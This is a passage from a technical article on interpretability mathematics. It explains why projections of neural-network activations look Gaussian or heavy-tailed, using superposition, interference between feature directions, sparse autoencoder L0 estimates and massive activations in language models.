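A single direction is harder to control than the pooled histogram. Meckes's bound on the average distance for individual directions shrinks only as m^(−2/13). Reeves gives a bound with an explicit constant of 40, but at m = 1,000 it exceeds the largest value the distance could take in either model. Bobkov and colleagues have a better rate, log m/√m, for vectors with uncorrelated coordinates and steady lengths. We can't expect a rate faster than 1/√m from these conditions alone, because the one-feature model's error is the sampling error of m coordinates.

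These results can also cover several directions together, but not many. Arnese and Lacker report that Meckes proved a joint Gaussian approximation for up to about 2 log m/log log m directions and found a counterexample beyond that. Dümbgen and Zerial accordingly warn against concluding that a whole data set is Gaussian just because several of its projections look normal.

### When lengths vary

If pairs of vectors are nearly orthogonal but their lengths differ, each vector h still contributes a Gaussian with variance ‖h‖²/m, so the histogram combines Gaussians of different widths. Dümbgen and Zerial show that the limit is a scale mixture of Gaussians, the distribution we get by drawing a variance V at random and then a Gaussian value with that variance. Its excess kurtosis is 3·Var(V)/(E[V])², which is never negative. For example, if V is 0.5 on half the inputs and 1.5 on the other half,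 the excess kurtosis is 0.75.

Dümbgen and Zerial give an example in which very few independent features are active. Each of m perpendicular features is active with probability λ/m and always has the same size, so the squared length is proportional to the number active, which approaches a Poisson distribution with mean λ as m grows. At λ = 1, about 37% of inputs have no active feature and project to exactly zero. Another 37% have one, 18% have two, and the rest have more. The projection's excess kurtosis is 3/λ, matching the earlier rule of 3/k for features of constant size.

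It also explains why independent features with k = 1 never give a Gaussian projection, by Lindeberg's condition, while the one-feature model does, even though both have one active feature on average. With independent features, the number of active features varies from input to input, so the length of the vector varies too.

Dasgupta and colleagues found the same pattern in three kinds of data unrelated to language models: images of handwritten 1s, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the sound "s". Typical random projections looked like scale mixtures of Gaussians in all three. Projections onto the directions of greatest variance suggested that non-Gaussian projections also existed.

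### Excess kurtosis from lengths alone

If the activation vectors have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, as they do after whitening, we can calculate their average excess kurtosis over all directions without knowing anything about the features.

- For a fixed h, averaging (u·h)⁴ over random u gives ‖h‖⁴ times the average fourth power of one coordinate of u. That average is 3/(m(m + 2)), the exact form of the value 3/m² used earlier.
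- Averaging over inputs as well gives 3·E[‖h‖⁴]/(m(m + 2)).
- The variance in every direction is E[‖h‖²]/m, so we divide by its square and subtract 3.

Write ρ = Var(‖h‖²)/(E[‖h‖²])² for the relative variance of the squared length. The result is

average excess kurtosis = 3(mρ − 2)/(m + 2) ≈ 3ρ − 6/m.

For large m this is close to 3ρ. The formula includes a small correction because even a Gaussian vector varies in length. Its squared length has ρ = 2/m, and for that value the formula gives exactly zero.

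The quantity behind this identity is Mardia's multivariate kurtosis. Under the definition in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026), it equals the average of ‖h‖⁴ for whitened data with mean zero. Subtracting the Gaussian value m(m + 2) gives the excess, and multiplying that excess by 3/(m(m + 2)) gives the average excess kurtosis over directions. *Shrinking the eigenvalues of M-estimators of covariance matrix* (2020) proves this relation for elliptical distributions, where every direction has the same excess kurtosis.

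If the variance differs between directions, a similar calculation gives an average weighted by squared variance:

weighted average excess kurtosis = 3(ρ − 2τ)/(1 + 2τ),

where τ is the square of Reeves's relative overlap. For the Gaussian confined to three dimensions, ρ = 2/3 and τ = 1/3, and the formula correctly gives zero.

### The sparse model again

In the running example, the squared length of h has two parts. One is the sum of the squared feature values, Σsᵢ², whose variance is about 3k = 300. The other comes from overlaps between features active together. Its variance is about 2k²/m = 20. The mean squared length is k = 100, so

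ρ = (3k + 2k²/m)/k² = 3/k + 2/m = 0.032.

Substituting this into the approximation 3ρ − 6/m cancels the 1/m terms and leaves 9/k, or 0.09. This matches the value from the cumulants, even though this calculation does not treat u·h as a sum.

The number of active features matters because the squared length is roughly the sum of their squared amplitudes. With 100 active features, these partly average out, and the squared length stays within about 18% of its mean on most inputs, whereas it varies much more with two or three. So the sum within an input helps produce the Gaussian in the sparse model, and it reduces the average excess kurtosis by making the length vary less from input to input.

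The following models all have 1,000 perpendicular features in 1,000 dimensions, equally likely to be active and with random signs.

| Active features per input | Size of an active feature | Squared length (mean ± standard deviation) | Excess kurtosis, average over random directions | Excess kurtosis, feature direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | Always 1 | 1 ± 0 | −0.006 | 997 |
| Exactly 100 | Always 1 | 100 ± 0 | −0.006 | 7 |
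| 100 on average, independent | Always 1 | 100 ± 9.5 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 1 on average, independent | Always 1 | 1 ± 1 | 3.0 | 997 |
| Exactly 1 | Gaussian | 1 ± 1.4 | 6.0 | 2,997 |

The models with exactly 1 and exactly 100 active features have the same average excess kurtosis along random directions. Across the three models that have an average of one active feature, it ranges from −0.006 to 6.0.

If random directions in a real network give Gaussian histograms of about the same width, we can conclude that the activation vectors, measured from their mean, have similar lengths and spread over many directions, but not that many features are active at once. An excess kurtosis of 0.09 would imply about 100 active features if we already knew that the features were independent with Gaussian amplitudes, but we can't learn that from the histogram. Heavy tails along random directions are just as ambiguous,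 because anything that makes some vectors longer than others will produce them.

Length also affects the far tails, because the inputs that land many standard deviations out along a random direction disproportionately have long activation vectors. Sodin (2018), in *Tail-sensitive Gaussian asymptotics for marginals of concentrated measures in high dimension*, proves that if the length is concentrated strongly enough, the distribution averaged over directions follows a Gaussian in its tails as well as near its centre.

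The lengths are always steady for log-concave distributions, a large class in which the logarithm of the density is a concave function. This rules out separate peaks and tails heavier than exponential. *Revisiting the Bobkov-Chistyakov-Götze theorem on approximately Gaussian marginals* (Klartag, 2026) proves that whitened log-concave data with mean zero are within a constant times 1/m of a Gaussian along most directions. The proof uses a recent bound, Var(‖h‖²) ≤ 8m, which by the identity above limits the average excess kurtosis to at most 18/(m + 2). Sparse features are outside this class because each one puts most of its probability on the single value zero, so we have to measure whether their lengths are steady.

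### Dividing each vector by its length

Some researchers divide each activation vector by its length before analysing it. This step, called row normalisation, sets ρ to zero. If the normalised vectors have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, the average excess kurtosis along random directions is then −6/(m + 2), however the features are distributed. In the last model in the table, row normalisation would change this average from 6.0 to −0.006. Excess kurtosis along the feature directions would fall from 2,997 to 997, so their tails would still be heavy.

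Liu and Han normalise in this way mainly to help their ICA algorithm converge, and they measure the excess kurtosis of random directions on the normalised vectors. The Diaconis–Freedman theorem predicts near-Gaussian values for any vectors of equal length that are well spread out, so we can learn little from these values about how the original vectors behave. The comparison with other directions is more informative, because Liu and Han measured all of them on the same normalised data.

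However, row normalisation doesn't guarantee a Gaussian. It fixes each vector's distance from the origin, but excess kurtosis depends on distances from the mean. If the normalised vectors have mean μ, the squared distance of a vector h from μ is 1 − 2h·μ + ‖μ‖², which still varies when μ is large and the vectors align with it to different degrees. Normalisation also doesn't separate vectors that overlap. If the vectors form two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin, they still do after normalisation, and their projections onto a typical random direction still form two bumps.

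## Why does a feature's own direction stay heavy-tailed, and how much does interference hide it?

A random direction gives every feature a small coefficient. If we project onto d₁, the direction of one particular feature, that feature's coefficient becomes 1 and the others stay small:

d₁·h = s₁ + Σ (d₁·dⱼ)sⱼ, summing over every j except 1.

The term s₁ is the signal, and the sum is the interference. The interference is close to Gaussian, like a projection onto a random direction, so the projection onto d₁ is the very heavy-tailed s₁ plus nearly Gaussian noise.

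How much of the heavy tail survives depends on the two variances. Suppose the features are independent, with the same variance v and excess kurtosis γ, and their directions are random. The signal has variance v. Each squared overlap (d₁·dⱼ)² averages 1/m, so the interference has a variance of about (n/m)v. The signal's share of the variance is

v / (v + (n/m)v) = 1/(1 + n/m).

Because fourth cumulants add, the signal contributes γ/(1 + n/m)² to the excess kurtosis along d₁, which is its own excess kurtosis times the square of its share of the variance. In the running example:

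- The signal has variance 0.005.
- The interference has variance 20 × 0.005 = 0.1.
- The signal's share is 1/21, a little under 5%.
- The signal contributes 597/21² = 1.35 to the excess kurtosis.
- The interference contributes another 0.08, for a total of about 1.4.

Interference reduces the excess kurtosis along d₁ from 597 to 1.4, which is still 16 times the 0.09 along a random direction. The difference is even larger in the far tails, where about 600 inputs per million lie more than five standard deviations from the mean along d₁, compared with 2.6 per million along a random direction. The feature is active on nearly all of those 600, but on only about 40% of the inputs beyond three standard deviations, so the signal is harder to separate from the noise at that lower threshold.

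### The contrast with a random direction

Dividing the signal's contribution by the background, the 3γ/n found along a random direction, gives the contrast between the two directions:

[γ/(1 + n/m)²] / [3γ/n] = n / (3(1 + n/m)²).

In the running example the contrast is 15. When n is far above m, it is roughly m²/(3n).

The activation probability p affects the result only through γ, which cancels. Sparser features have heavier tails, which raises the excess kurtosis along their own directions and along random directions by the same factor. Rare features still need more data because their sampling error is larger.

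The following table keeps m = 1,000 and k = 100 and varies the number of features.

| Features (n) | Signal's share of variance | Excess kurtosis along d₁ | Excess kurtosis along a random direction | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 6.8 | 0.08 | 83 |
| 5,000 | 17% | 4.1 | 0.09 | 46 |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 1.4 | 0.09 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| 333,000 | 0.3% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
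| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

When n is near m²/3, or about 333,000 features here, the feature adds only as much excess kurtosis as the background already has, so its direction has only twice the excess kurtosis of a random one. But about 40 inputs per million still fall beyond five standard deviations along d₁, compared with 2.6 along a random direction. A statistic that gives more weight to the far tail could therefore detect features in somewhat denser mixtures than excess kurtosis can.

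The same ratio appears in an optimisation problem. Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, studied the sum of fourth powers Σ(aᵢ·x)⁴ for n random Gaussian vectors aᵢ in m dimensions. Apart from scaling, this is the numerator of the kurtosis formula when all features are alike. The sum averages 3n at a random unit vector x and is about m² when x points along one of the aᵢ.

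Ge and Ma proved that if n lies well between m and m², the only local maxima noticeably above the random level are 2n points, one close to each aᵢ and one close to its opposite. A search that starts slightly above the random level and climbs will therefore reach a feature direction. Earlier results required the search to start at a value of order m². The theorem assumes random directions and equal features, and it applies to the exact sum, without the sampling noise of a histogram.

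Feature directions are still hard to find by chance. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and d₁, the feature's contribution to the excess kurtosis along u is multiplied by about c⁴. The contribution falls by half at 33 degrees and to a sixteenth at 60 degrees, where it is about 0.09 in the running example, no more than the background. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 88 degrees apart, so sampling random directions would practically never reveal a feature. An approximate direction is good enough, though, since one that is 26 degrees off keeps about two thirds of the feature's contribution.

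### Reading a single activation

Reading a feature's value on one input can be easier than detecting the feature from its histogram. When 100 features are active, the interference along d₁ has a standard deviation of √(k/m) = √0.1, or 0.32, so an activation of size 1 is about three standard deviations from zero. The signal still supplies less than 5% of the variance over all inputs because it is usually absent.

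The noise in a single reading depends on k/m, whereas the contrast between histograms depends on n and m. To see how the two are related, we can rewrite the signal's contribution to excess kurtosis. For sparse features with Gaussian amplitudes, and n far above m, it is about

(3/p) · (m/n)² = 3p · (m/k)².

The second factor is the fourth power of √(m/k), the number of standard deviations by which an activation of size 1 stands out. The factor p is how often the feature is active. A histogram therefore depends on both, and either kind of detection can succeed where the other fails:

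- **Two million features, each active with probability 0.00005.** In 1,000 dimensions the active number is still 100, so an activation of size 1 still stands three standard deviations out. But the contrast is only 0.17. Excess kurtosis is 0.105 along a feature direction and 0.09 along a random one.
- **Two thousand features, each active half the time.** The active number is 1,000, so the interference has a standard deviation of 1 and hides an activation of size 1. Yet the contrast is 74. Excess kurtosis is 0.33 along a feature direction and 0.0045 along a random one, a difference that a million inputs would reveal clearly.

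Three standard deviations is enough when we care about one feature, but not when we want to know which of 20,000 are active. Suppose we call a feature active whenever its reading exceeds 1 in magnitude. On an average input in the running example, this rule would flag about 34 of the 100 active features and roughly 40 of the 19,900 inactive ones.

Vompa's bound shows that for 100 active features of size at most 1, with random directions, about 12,000 dimensions are enough to keep every reading within 0.5 of its true value with 99% probability. This sufficient width grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of active features and n is the total number, so adding features requires little extra width if k stays the same.

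A stricter requirement is that one fixed linear readout work for every combination of k active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, proved that the necessary width then grows nearly as k². The worst combinations cause far more interference than typical ones. In the running example, if the 100 features that overlap most with d₁ were all active at size 1, with signs that made their contributions add up, the interference would be about 9.8 instead of the usual 0.32. Independent features almost never produce such a combination, so it barely affects the histogram.

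### Can a cleverer arrangement reduce interference?

Training might arrange feature directions so that they overlap less than random ones. The Welch bound limits how much this can help. As *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) explains, it arose from work on code-division multiple access (CDMA), a technique that lets many radio users share the same band by giving each a different code. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n > m, the average squared overlap between distinct vectors is at least

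(n − m) / ((n − 1)m).

Shi and colleagues sketch the proof, which uses the matrix of all the overlaps:

- Put the feature directions in the columns of a matrix W. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps, including n ones on the diagonal.
- The eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero.
- The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This is smallest when m eigenvalues all equal n/m, which gives n²/m.
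- Subtracting the n diagonal ones leaves at least n(n − m)/m, shared among n(n − 1) ordered pairs.

Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The best arrangement therefore lowers this average by a fraction of about m/n, or 5% in the running example. This reduces the interference variance from 0.1 to 0.095 and raises the signal's contribution to excess kurtosis only from 1.35 to 1.49.

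The arrangement of the feature directions matters much more when the number of features is close to the number of dimensions. With 1,100 features in 1,000 dimensions, the signal's share of the variance would be 48% for random directions and 91% for the best arrangement.

The Welch bound applies to the average over features, so a network could give one feature a dimension of its own, with no interference, and crowd the others into the remaining 999 dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe feature capacity, which for unit directions equals 1/Σⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)², where the sum includes j = i. If all features have the same variance, this is the signal's share of the variance along dᵢ. The capacities add up to at most m, so the average share cannot exceed m/n. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, five features share two dimensions and each has a capacity of 2/5.

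Good arrangements can reduce the largest overlaps more. In the running example, the largest overlap between random directions is a little under 0.2, while the Welch bound allows it to be as low as 0.031. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that trained toy models tend toward such arrangements. The directions of their more important features had more nearly equal overlaps than random vectors, but the mean squared overlap was still about 1/m. Equal overlaps would make the interference more Gaussian without making it much smaller.

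Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps in the output heads of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output head has one vector for each token, a word or word piece, and uses it to score that token as the next one. After they scaled these vectors to unit length, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m with increasing width. This supports using 1/m for trained networks, although features in the middle layers may be arranged differently from output tokens.

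### When another reading direction helps

We don't have to read a feature along the direction in which the network writes it. Garg and colleagues give each feature a representation vector, which the network adds to the activation, and a separate probe vector for reading the feature back. For a reading direction u, the signal's share of the variance is

v₁(u·d₁)² / (variance of u·h).

If the activation vectors have an invertible covariance matrix C, the share is largest when the reading direction u is proportional to C⁻¹d₁. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns u away from directions in which the activations vary a lot, where interference is strongest.

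In a dense mixture of similar features, interference is strong in every direction, so reading a feature along a direction other than its own gains little. Along the best reading direction for feature i, its share of the variance is vᵢdᵢᵀC⁻¹dᵢ. For independent features, C = Σvᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ, so the shares add up to the trace of C⁻¹C, which is m. The average share is therefore m/n, or 5.0% in the running example, compared with about 4.8% along the features' own directions.

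If the directions meet the Welch bound exactly and the features have equal variance, the covariance matrix C is a multiple of the identity. C⁻¹d₁ then points along d₁, so using it in place of d₁ gains nothing. *Joint Receiver and Transmitter Optimization for Energy-Efficient CDMA Communications* (2007) derives the same kind of covariance matrix for an overcrowded radio channel in which every user's signal arrives with equal power.

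Shi and colleagues report an apparently much larger gain for this arrangement. The best linear readout has a squared error n/m times smaller than a readout along the features' own directions, a factor of 20 for our values of n and m. It achieves this by multiplying each reading by m/n, which reduces the error of noisy estimates but doesn't change the shape of their histogram, so excess kurtosis stays the same.

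Using a direction u other than d₁ can help a great deal when there are no more features than dimensions. With 1,000 random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions and each feature active 10% of the time, the excess kurtosis along d₁ is about 7. A direction perpendicular to the other 999 features removes all the interference and restores the full 27. But this direction is typically about 88 degrees from d₁, so it picks up only about 3% of the signal's size, and even a little noise from outside the feature model could overwhelm it. A different direction can also help when a few strong features cause most of the interference, because u can avoid them while staying close to d₁.

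A search for heavy-tailed projections therefore finds good reading directions, which may differ from the feature directions. In their ICA method, Liu and Han use a reading map to compute each component's values and a separate writing map to compare components with a sparse autoencoder's directions.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a decoder often puts weight on locations with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data. In the feature model, multiplying the best reading direction C⁻¹d₁ by C also recovers d₁.

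### Removing interference with a nonlinear readout

The limit of m/n applies only to linear readouts. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two independent features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so h = s₁ − s₂. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature. A nonlinear readout can assign positive values of h to the first feature and negative values to the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are active. If each feature is active with probability 0.005, the nonlinear readout recovers 99.5% of the variance.

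With many features, a decoder has to find which of them best account for the whole activation vector. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls this "explaining away". If other active features already account for a large reading along d₁, the reading is weaker evidence that feature 1 is active. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse optimisation methods can recover every combination of k active features with a width of order k log(n/k), if the directions are suitable.

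Vompa tested this idea on Qwen3-4B, a language model, using sparse autoencoders that allowed 32 active features per input. When he replaced the model's activations with a standard autoencoder's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.10. The loss rose by only 0.04 with a version that finds one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next. A method that repeatedly corrects all the features together was no better than the standard autoencoder after 4 rounds and worse after 8 or 16. Removing interference step by step can help in a trained network, but whether it does depends on the method.

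A decoder's output can be much more heavy-tailed than the projection onto the same feature's direction, but part of that difference may come from the decoder's nonlinearity. If we take a Gaussian variable and set everything less than three standard deviations above its mean to zero, the result is zero on 99.9% of inputs and very heavy-tailed, even though no sparse feature was present. A fair comparison with random directions therefore uses the projections before thresholding.

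### Interference in trained networks

Some recent work measures interference by its effect on a network or a decoder, which can differ from its effect on a histogram. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) multiplies the overlap between two sparse autoencoder directions by the average product of their activations. By this measure, two overlapping features that are never active together do not interfere, but they still interfere in the histogram along d₁, because an overlapping feature shifts the projection whenever it is active, even when feature 1 is absent. Interference also isn't always harmful to a decoder, since correlated features can reinforce one another, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

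Interference also affects the connections between features. The strength of a direct connection depends on the overlap between the direction one feature writes to and the direction another reads from, so unrelated features can be strongly connected by accident. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these accidental connections in small artificial models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) then looked for them in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream.

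In that transformer, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effect is about a thousand times smaller than those of the most influential connections from "IN", partly because other parts of the network outweigh it. Removing the least influential 70% of all connections between the model's components raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

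So a network can carry a lot of interference that hardly changes its predictions. That interference still appears in the histograms, because the projection onto d₁ includes the full contribution of every overlapping feature, even if later parts of the network cancel or ignore it.

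## What happens when a few features carry most of the activity?

The Gaussian shape along a random direction comes from adding many contributions of similar size. A network with a huge number of features can still lack these if only one or two features are active on a typical input, or if a hundred are active but one is far larger than the rest. In both cases, the sum effectively has only a few terms.

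### Few active features

Suppose we keep the 20,000 features and 1,000 dimensions of the running example but make every feature rarer. The 9/k rule gives the excess kurtosis along a random direction, and we get the tail figures by adding up the distributions for each possible number of active features.

| Active number (k) | Inputs with no active feature | Excess kurtosis along a random direction | Inputs per million beyond five standard deviations |
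|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | practically none | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 14% | 4.5 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 37% | 9.0 | 3,400 |

The centre of the histogram still looks like a bell curve with ten active features, but not with one or two. With one active feature (k = 1), the far tail is almost as heavy as that of a single feature in the original example.

An input has no active feature with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−k) when p is small. The activation vector is then zero, and so is its projection onto every direction, which puts a spike at the centre of every histogram. Real activation vectors are never exactly zero, so in a network we should expect a narrow peak instead. At k = 1, leaving out the inputs with no active feature roughly halves the excess kurtosis, from 9.0 to 4.6. At k = 10, these inputs are so rare that leaving them out makes no difference.

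The rest comes from differences in length among the other activation vectors. If exactly k features were active on every input, Gaussian amplitudes alone would give an excess kurtosis of 6/k. With k = 2, for example, the projection follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 3. Letting the number of active features vary adds another 3/k. Fixing both the number and the size of the active features would remove the excess, as it did in the one-feature model.

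At k = 1, feature directions still stand out by the same factor of 16, with an excess kurtosis of about 144. But a researcher who expected random directions to look Gaussian, and took any heavy tail as a sign of a feature, would mistake random directions for features.

### How many features are active in a language model?

Most estimates of k come from counting how many dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder are active on each token, a number called L0. But whoever trains the autoencoder largely decides what L0 will be.

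*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of autoencoders for seven Qwen language models, fixes L0 at either 50 or 100. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it includes one autoencoder with 32,000 entries and an L0 of 50, and another with 128,000 entries and an L0 of 100. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used an L0 of 32 for both trained Pythia models and copies with random weights.

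The L0 that reconstructs the activations best isn't necessarily the right one, because a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the true one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this in a toy model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one given the true feature directions and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder achieved its lower error by mixing correlated features together.

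Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked instead at how much the dictionary directions overlap. In the toy model, the average overlap was lowest when L0 was 11, the correct value. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 entries on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the autoencoders were best at classifying text using only a few entries at roughly the same L0. The estimate isn't precise. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the lowest overlap was at an L0 of about 200 for one type of autoencoder and 250 to 300 for another. Some of the curves were nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

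If k in the running example equalled these L0 values, the excess kurtosis along random directions would be about 0.05 for an L0 of 200 and about 0.3 for an L0 of 32. Both are close to Gaussian. The true k may also be higher than L0, because autoencoders miss part of the activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 64 active entries on a range of language models. The autoencoders left unexplained 12–33% of the variance outside the single direction of greatest variance.

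So a language model probably has enough active features for the mixture to look Gaussian, if number were all that mattered. But L0 counts a barely active feature the same as a very large one, and differences in size strongly affect how Gaussian the mixture looks.

### Unequal features

Let vᵢ be the variance that feature i contributes to the activation vector. The effective number of features is

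(Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ².

The effective number of features is n if n features contribute equally to the variance, and close to 1 if one feature supplies nearly all of it. When all the features have the same excess kurtosis γ and none dominates, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is about 3γ divided by the effective number.

Features can contribute unequal variances because some are active more often or because some are larger when active, and the effect on the histogram is very different. Write aᵢ for the typical size (the root mean square) of feature i when it is active, which we can call its loudness. Then vᵢ = pᵢaᵢ². For rare features with Gaussian amplitudes, none of them dominant, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is about

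9 · Σpᵢaᵢ⁴ / (Σpᵢaᵢ²)².

If all the features are equally strong when active, the aᵢ cancel and the excess kurtosis is again about 9/k, however unequal the frequencies are. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 features are each active on a quarter of inputs, and so account for 50 of the 100 active features on an average input. The effective number of features drops from 20,000 to about 790, yet the excess kurtosis falls slightly, from 0.09 to 0.08, because common features have lighter tails than rare ones. A low effective number is therefore a warning sign, but it makes the mixture less Gaussian only if the dominant features are themselves heavy-tailed.

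In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the 1,024 features of a toy model very unequal frequencies. The probability that a feature is active falls as a power of its rank, and the probabilities add up to 1, so one feature is active on average (k = 1). With one of the gentler powers they tried, 1.1, the effective number of features is only about 24. The model's hidden activations would have an excess kurtosis of roughly 5 along random directions. Almost all of that comes from the small k, since equal frequencies would give about 5.4.

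Loudness matters more because excess kurtosis depends on its fourth power. Suppose the logarithm of loudness is Gaussian, with about two thirds of features within a factor of two of the median. This seemingly modest spread raises the excess kurtosis in the running example from 0.09 to about 0.6. A hundred active features then behave like 15 equally loud ones.

#### One feature that is 100 times louder

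Suppose 19,999 features stay the same and one feature's activation becomes 100 times larger, though it is still active on only 0.5% of inputs. Its variance rises from 0.005 to 0.005 × 100² = 50. The others together contribute 100, so it supplies a third of the total variance. The effective number of features is then about 9, because this feature's squared share is (1/3)² = 1/9 and the others add almost nothing to the sum of squared shares.

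The loud feature's share of the variance along a random direction u depends on the overlap between u and the loud feature's direction d₁. We can write this overlap as z/√1,000, where z is approximately a unit Gaussian number. Then:

- The loud feature contributes 50z²/1,000 = 0.05z² to the variance along u.
- The other features contribute about 0.1.
- The loud feature's share is therefore z²/(z² + 2).
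- The excess kurtosis along u is about 597 times the square of that share, plus less than 0.1 from the other features.

The median value of z² is 0.455, which gives a share of 19% and an excess kurtosis of about 20. But a tenth of random directions are nearly perpendicular to d₁ and have an excess kurtosis of about 0.1 or less, while another tenth have nearly 200 or more.

A histogram along the median direction would still look like a bell curve at first glance, because the loud feature is absent from 99.5% of inputs and their projections are unchanged. On the other 0.5%, the feature typically moves the projection by more than six times the width of the bell. Removing those inputs would bring the excess kurtosis back to 0.09.

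The loud feature also makes it hard to tell the other features' directions from random ones by their kurtosis. An ordinary feature's direction overlaps with d₁ about as much as a random direction does, so it picks up about as much of the loud feature. At the median overlap, the excess kurtosis is 19.9 along an ordinary feature's direction and 20.5 along a random one, compared with a contrast of 16 to 1 in the original example. The ordinary feature's own heavy tail adds only about 0.9, and its extra variance dilutes the loud feature's contribution by more than that.

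### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Many transformers have something very similar to this loud feature. On a few tokens, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these values massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying such coordinates, in GPT-2, in 2021.

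A massive activation is commonly defined as a coordinate whose magnitude is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same vector. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recent open models on about 19.5 million tokens of text and found massive activations in 20 of them. Across models, the largest value ranged from around 100 to about 700,000 (in Gemma3-27B-it) and did not depend simply on model size. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than those of comparable ordinary models.

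*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add these extreme values to the residual stream, where they persist until a late block cancels them. The affected coordinates spike together in nearly fixed proportions, so a massive activation behaves like a single feature with a fixed direction. This feature is absent from most tokens and extremely large on the rest.

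The spike depends mostly on a token's position. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first in the text but rarely did so elsewhere. Punctuation marks and line breaks can also trigger one.

A few very large coordinates affect the projection onto almost every random direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, Chen, Tian and colleagues recorded a coordinate of 13,248 in a vector whose coordinates had a median magnitude of 5. The entries of a random unit vector typically have a magnitude of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. This one coordinate would therefore typically shift the projection by about 220, compared with roughly 10 for all the ordinary coordinates together.

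Delisle and Tan measured the effect on variance in ten models. In the middle layers, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. The share was 97% in Llama-3.1-8B, and it fell to 3% when they left out the first token of each passage.

We can use this to estimate how the first token affects the excess kurtosis of a random direction. Delisle and Tan cut their passages at 128 tokens, so we assume that one token in 128 has the outlier, always at the same size. The excess kurtosis along the outlier's own direction would then be about 123. With 97% of the variance in that direction, the median random direction would have an excess kurtosis of more than 100. Whether random directions look Gaussian could therefore depend on whether the first token of each passage is included.

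The choice of tokens might also explain an apparent conflict between studies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B's activations grew gradually to a maximum of only 30 to 40, and that it took hundreds of components to account for their variance. In a closely related model, 97% of the variance was in one direction. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two analyses treated the first token differently.

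Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the leading direction still had 99.7% of the variance without it. But the outliers were still confined to few tokens. When Delisle and Tan evaluated the Qwen-Scope autoencoders, they tested removing activation vectors longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the vectors in the early and middle layers they tested, which stopped the dominant direction from distorting their measurements.

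Massive activations can also make L0 misleading as a count of active features. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of a standard autoencoder's 64 active entries were for directions partly aligned with the dominant one, so the autoencoder was mostly reconstructing a single feature.

#### Constant offsets are different

"Outlier dimension" can also mean a coordinate that is large on every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this kind in language, vision, protein and genomic models. They found that the ratio of the mean activation vector's length to the spread of activations around it was below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

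A constant offset causes serious trouble for autoencoders, because many of their entries never become active. But it shifts a histogram without changing its shape, so a plot showing that some coordinates are much larger than others isn't enough to determine whether random directions will have heavy tails. We also need to know whether those coordinates are large on all tokens or only on a few.

#### Are massive activations necessary?

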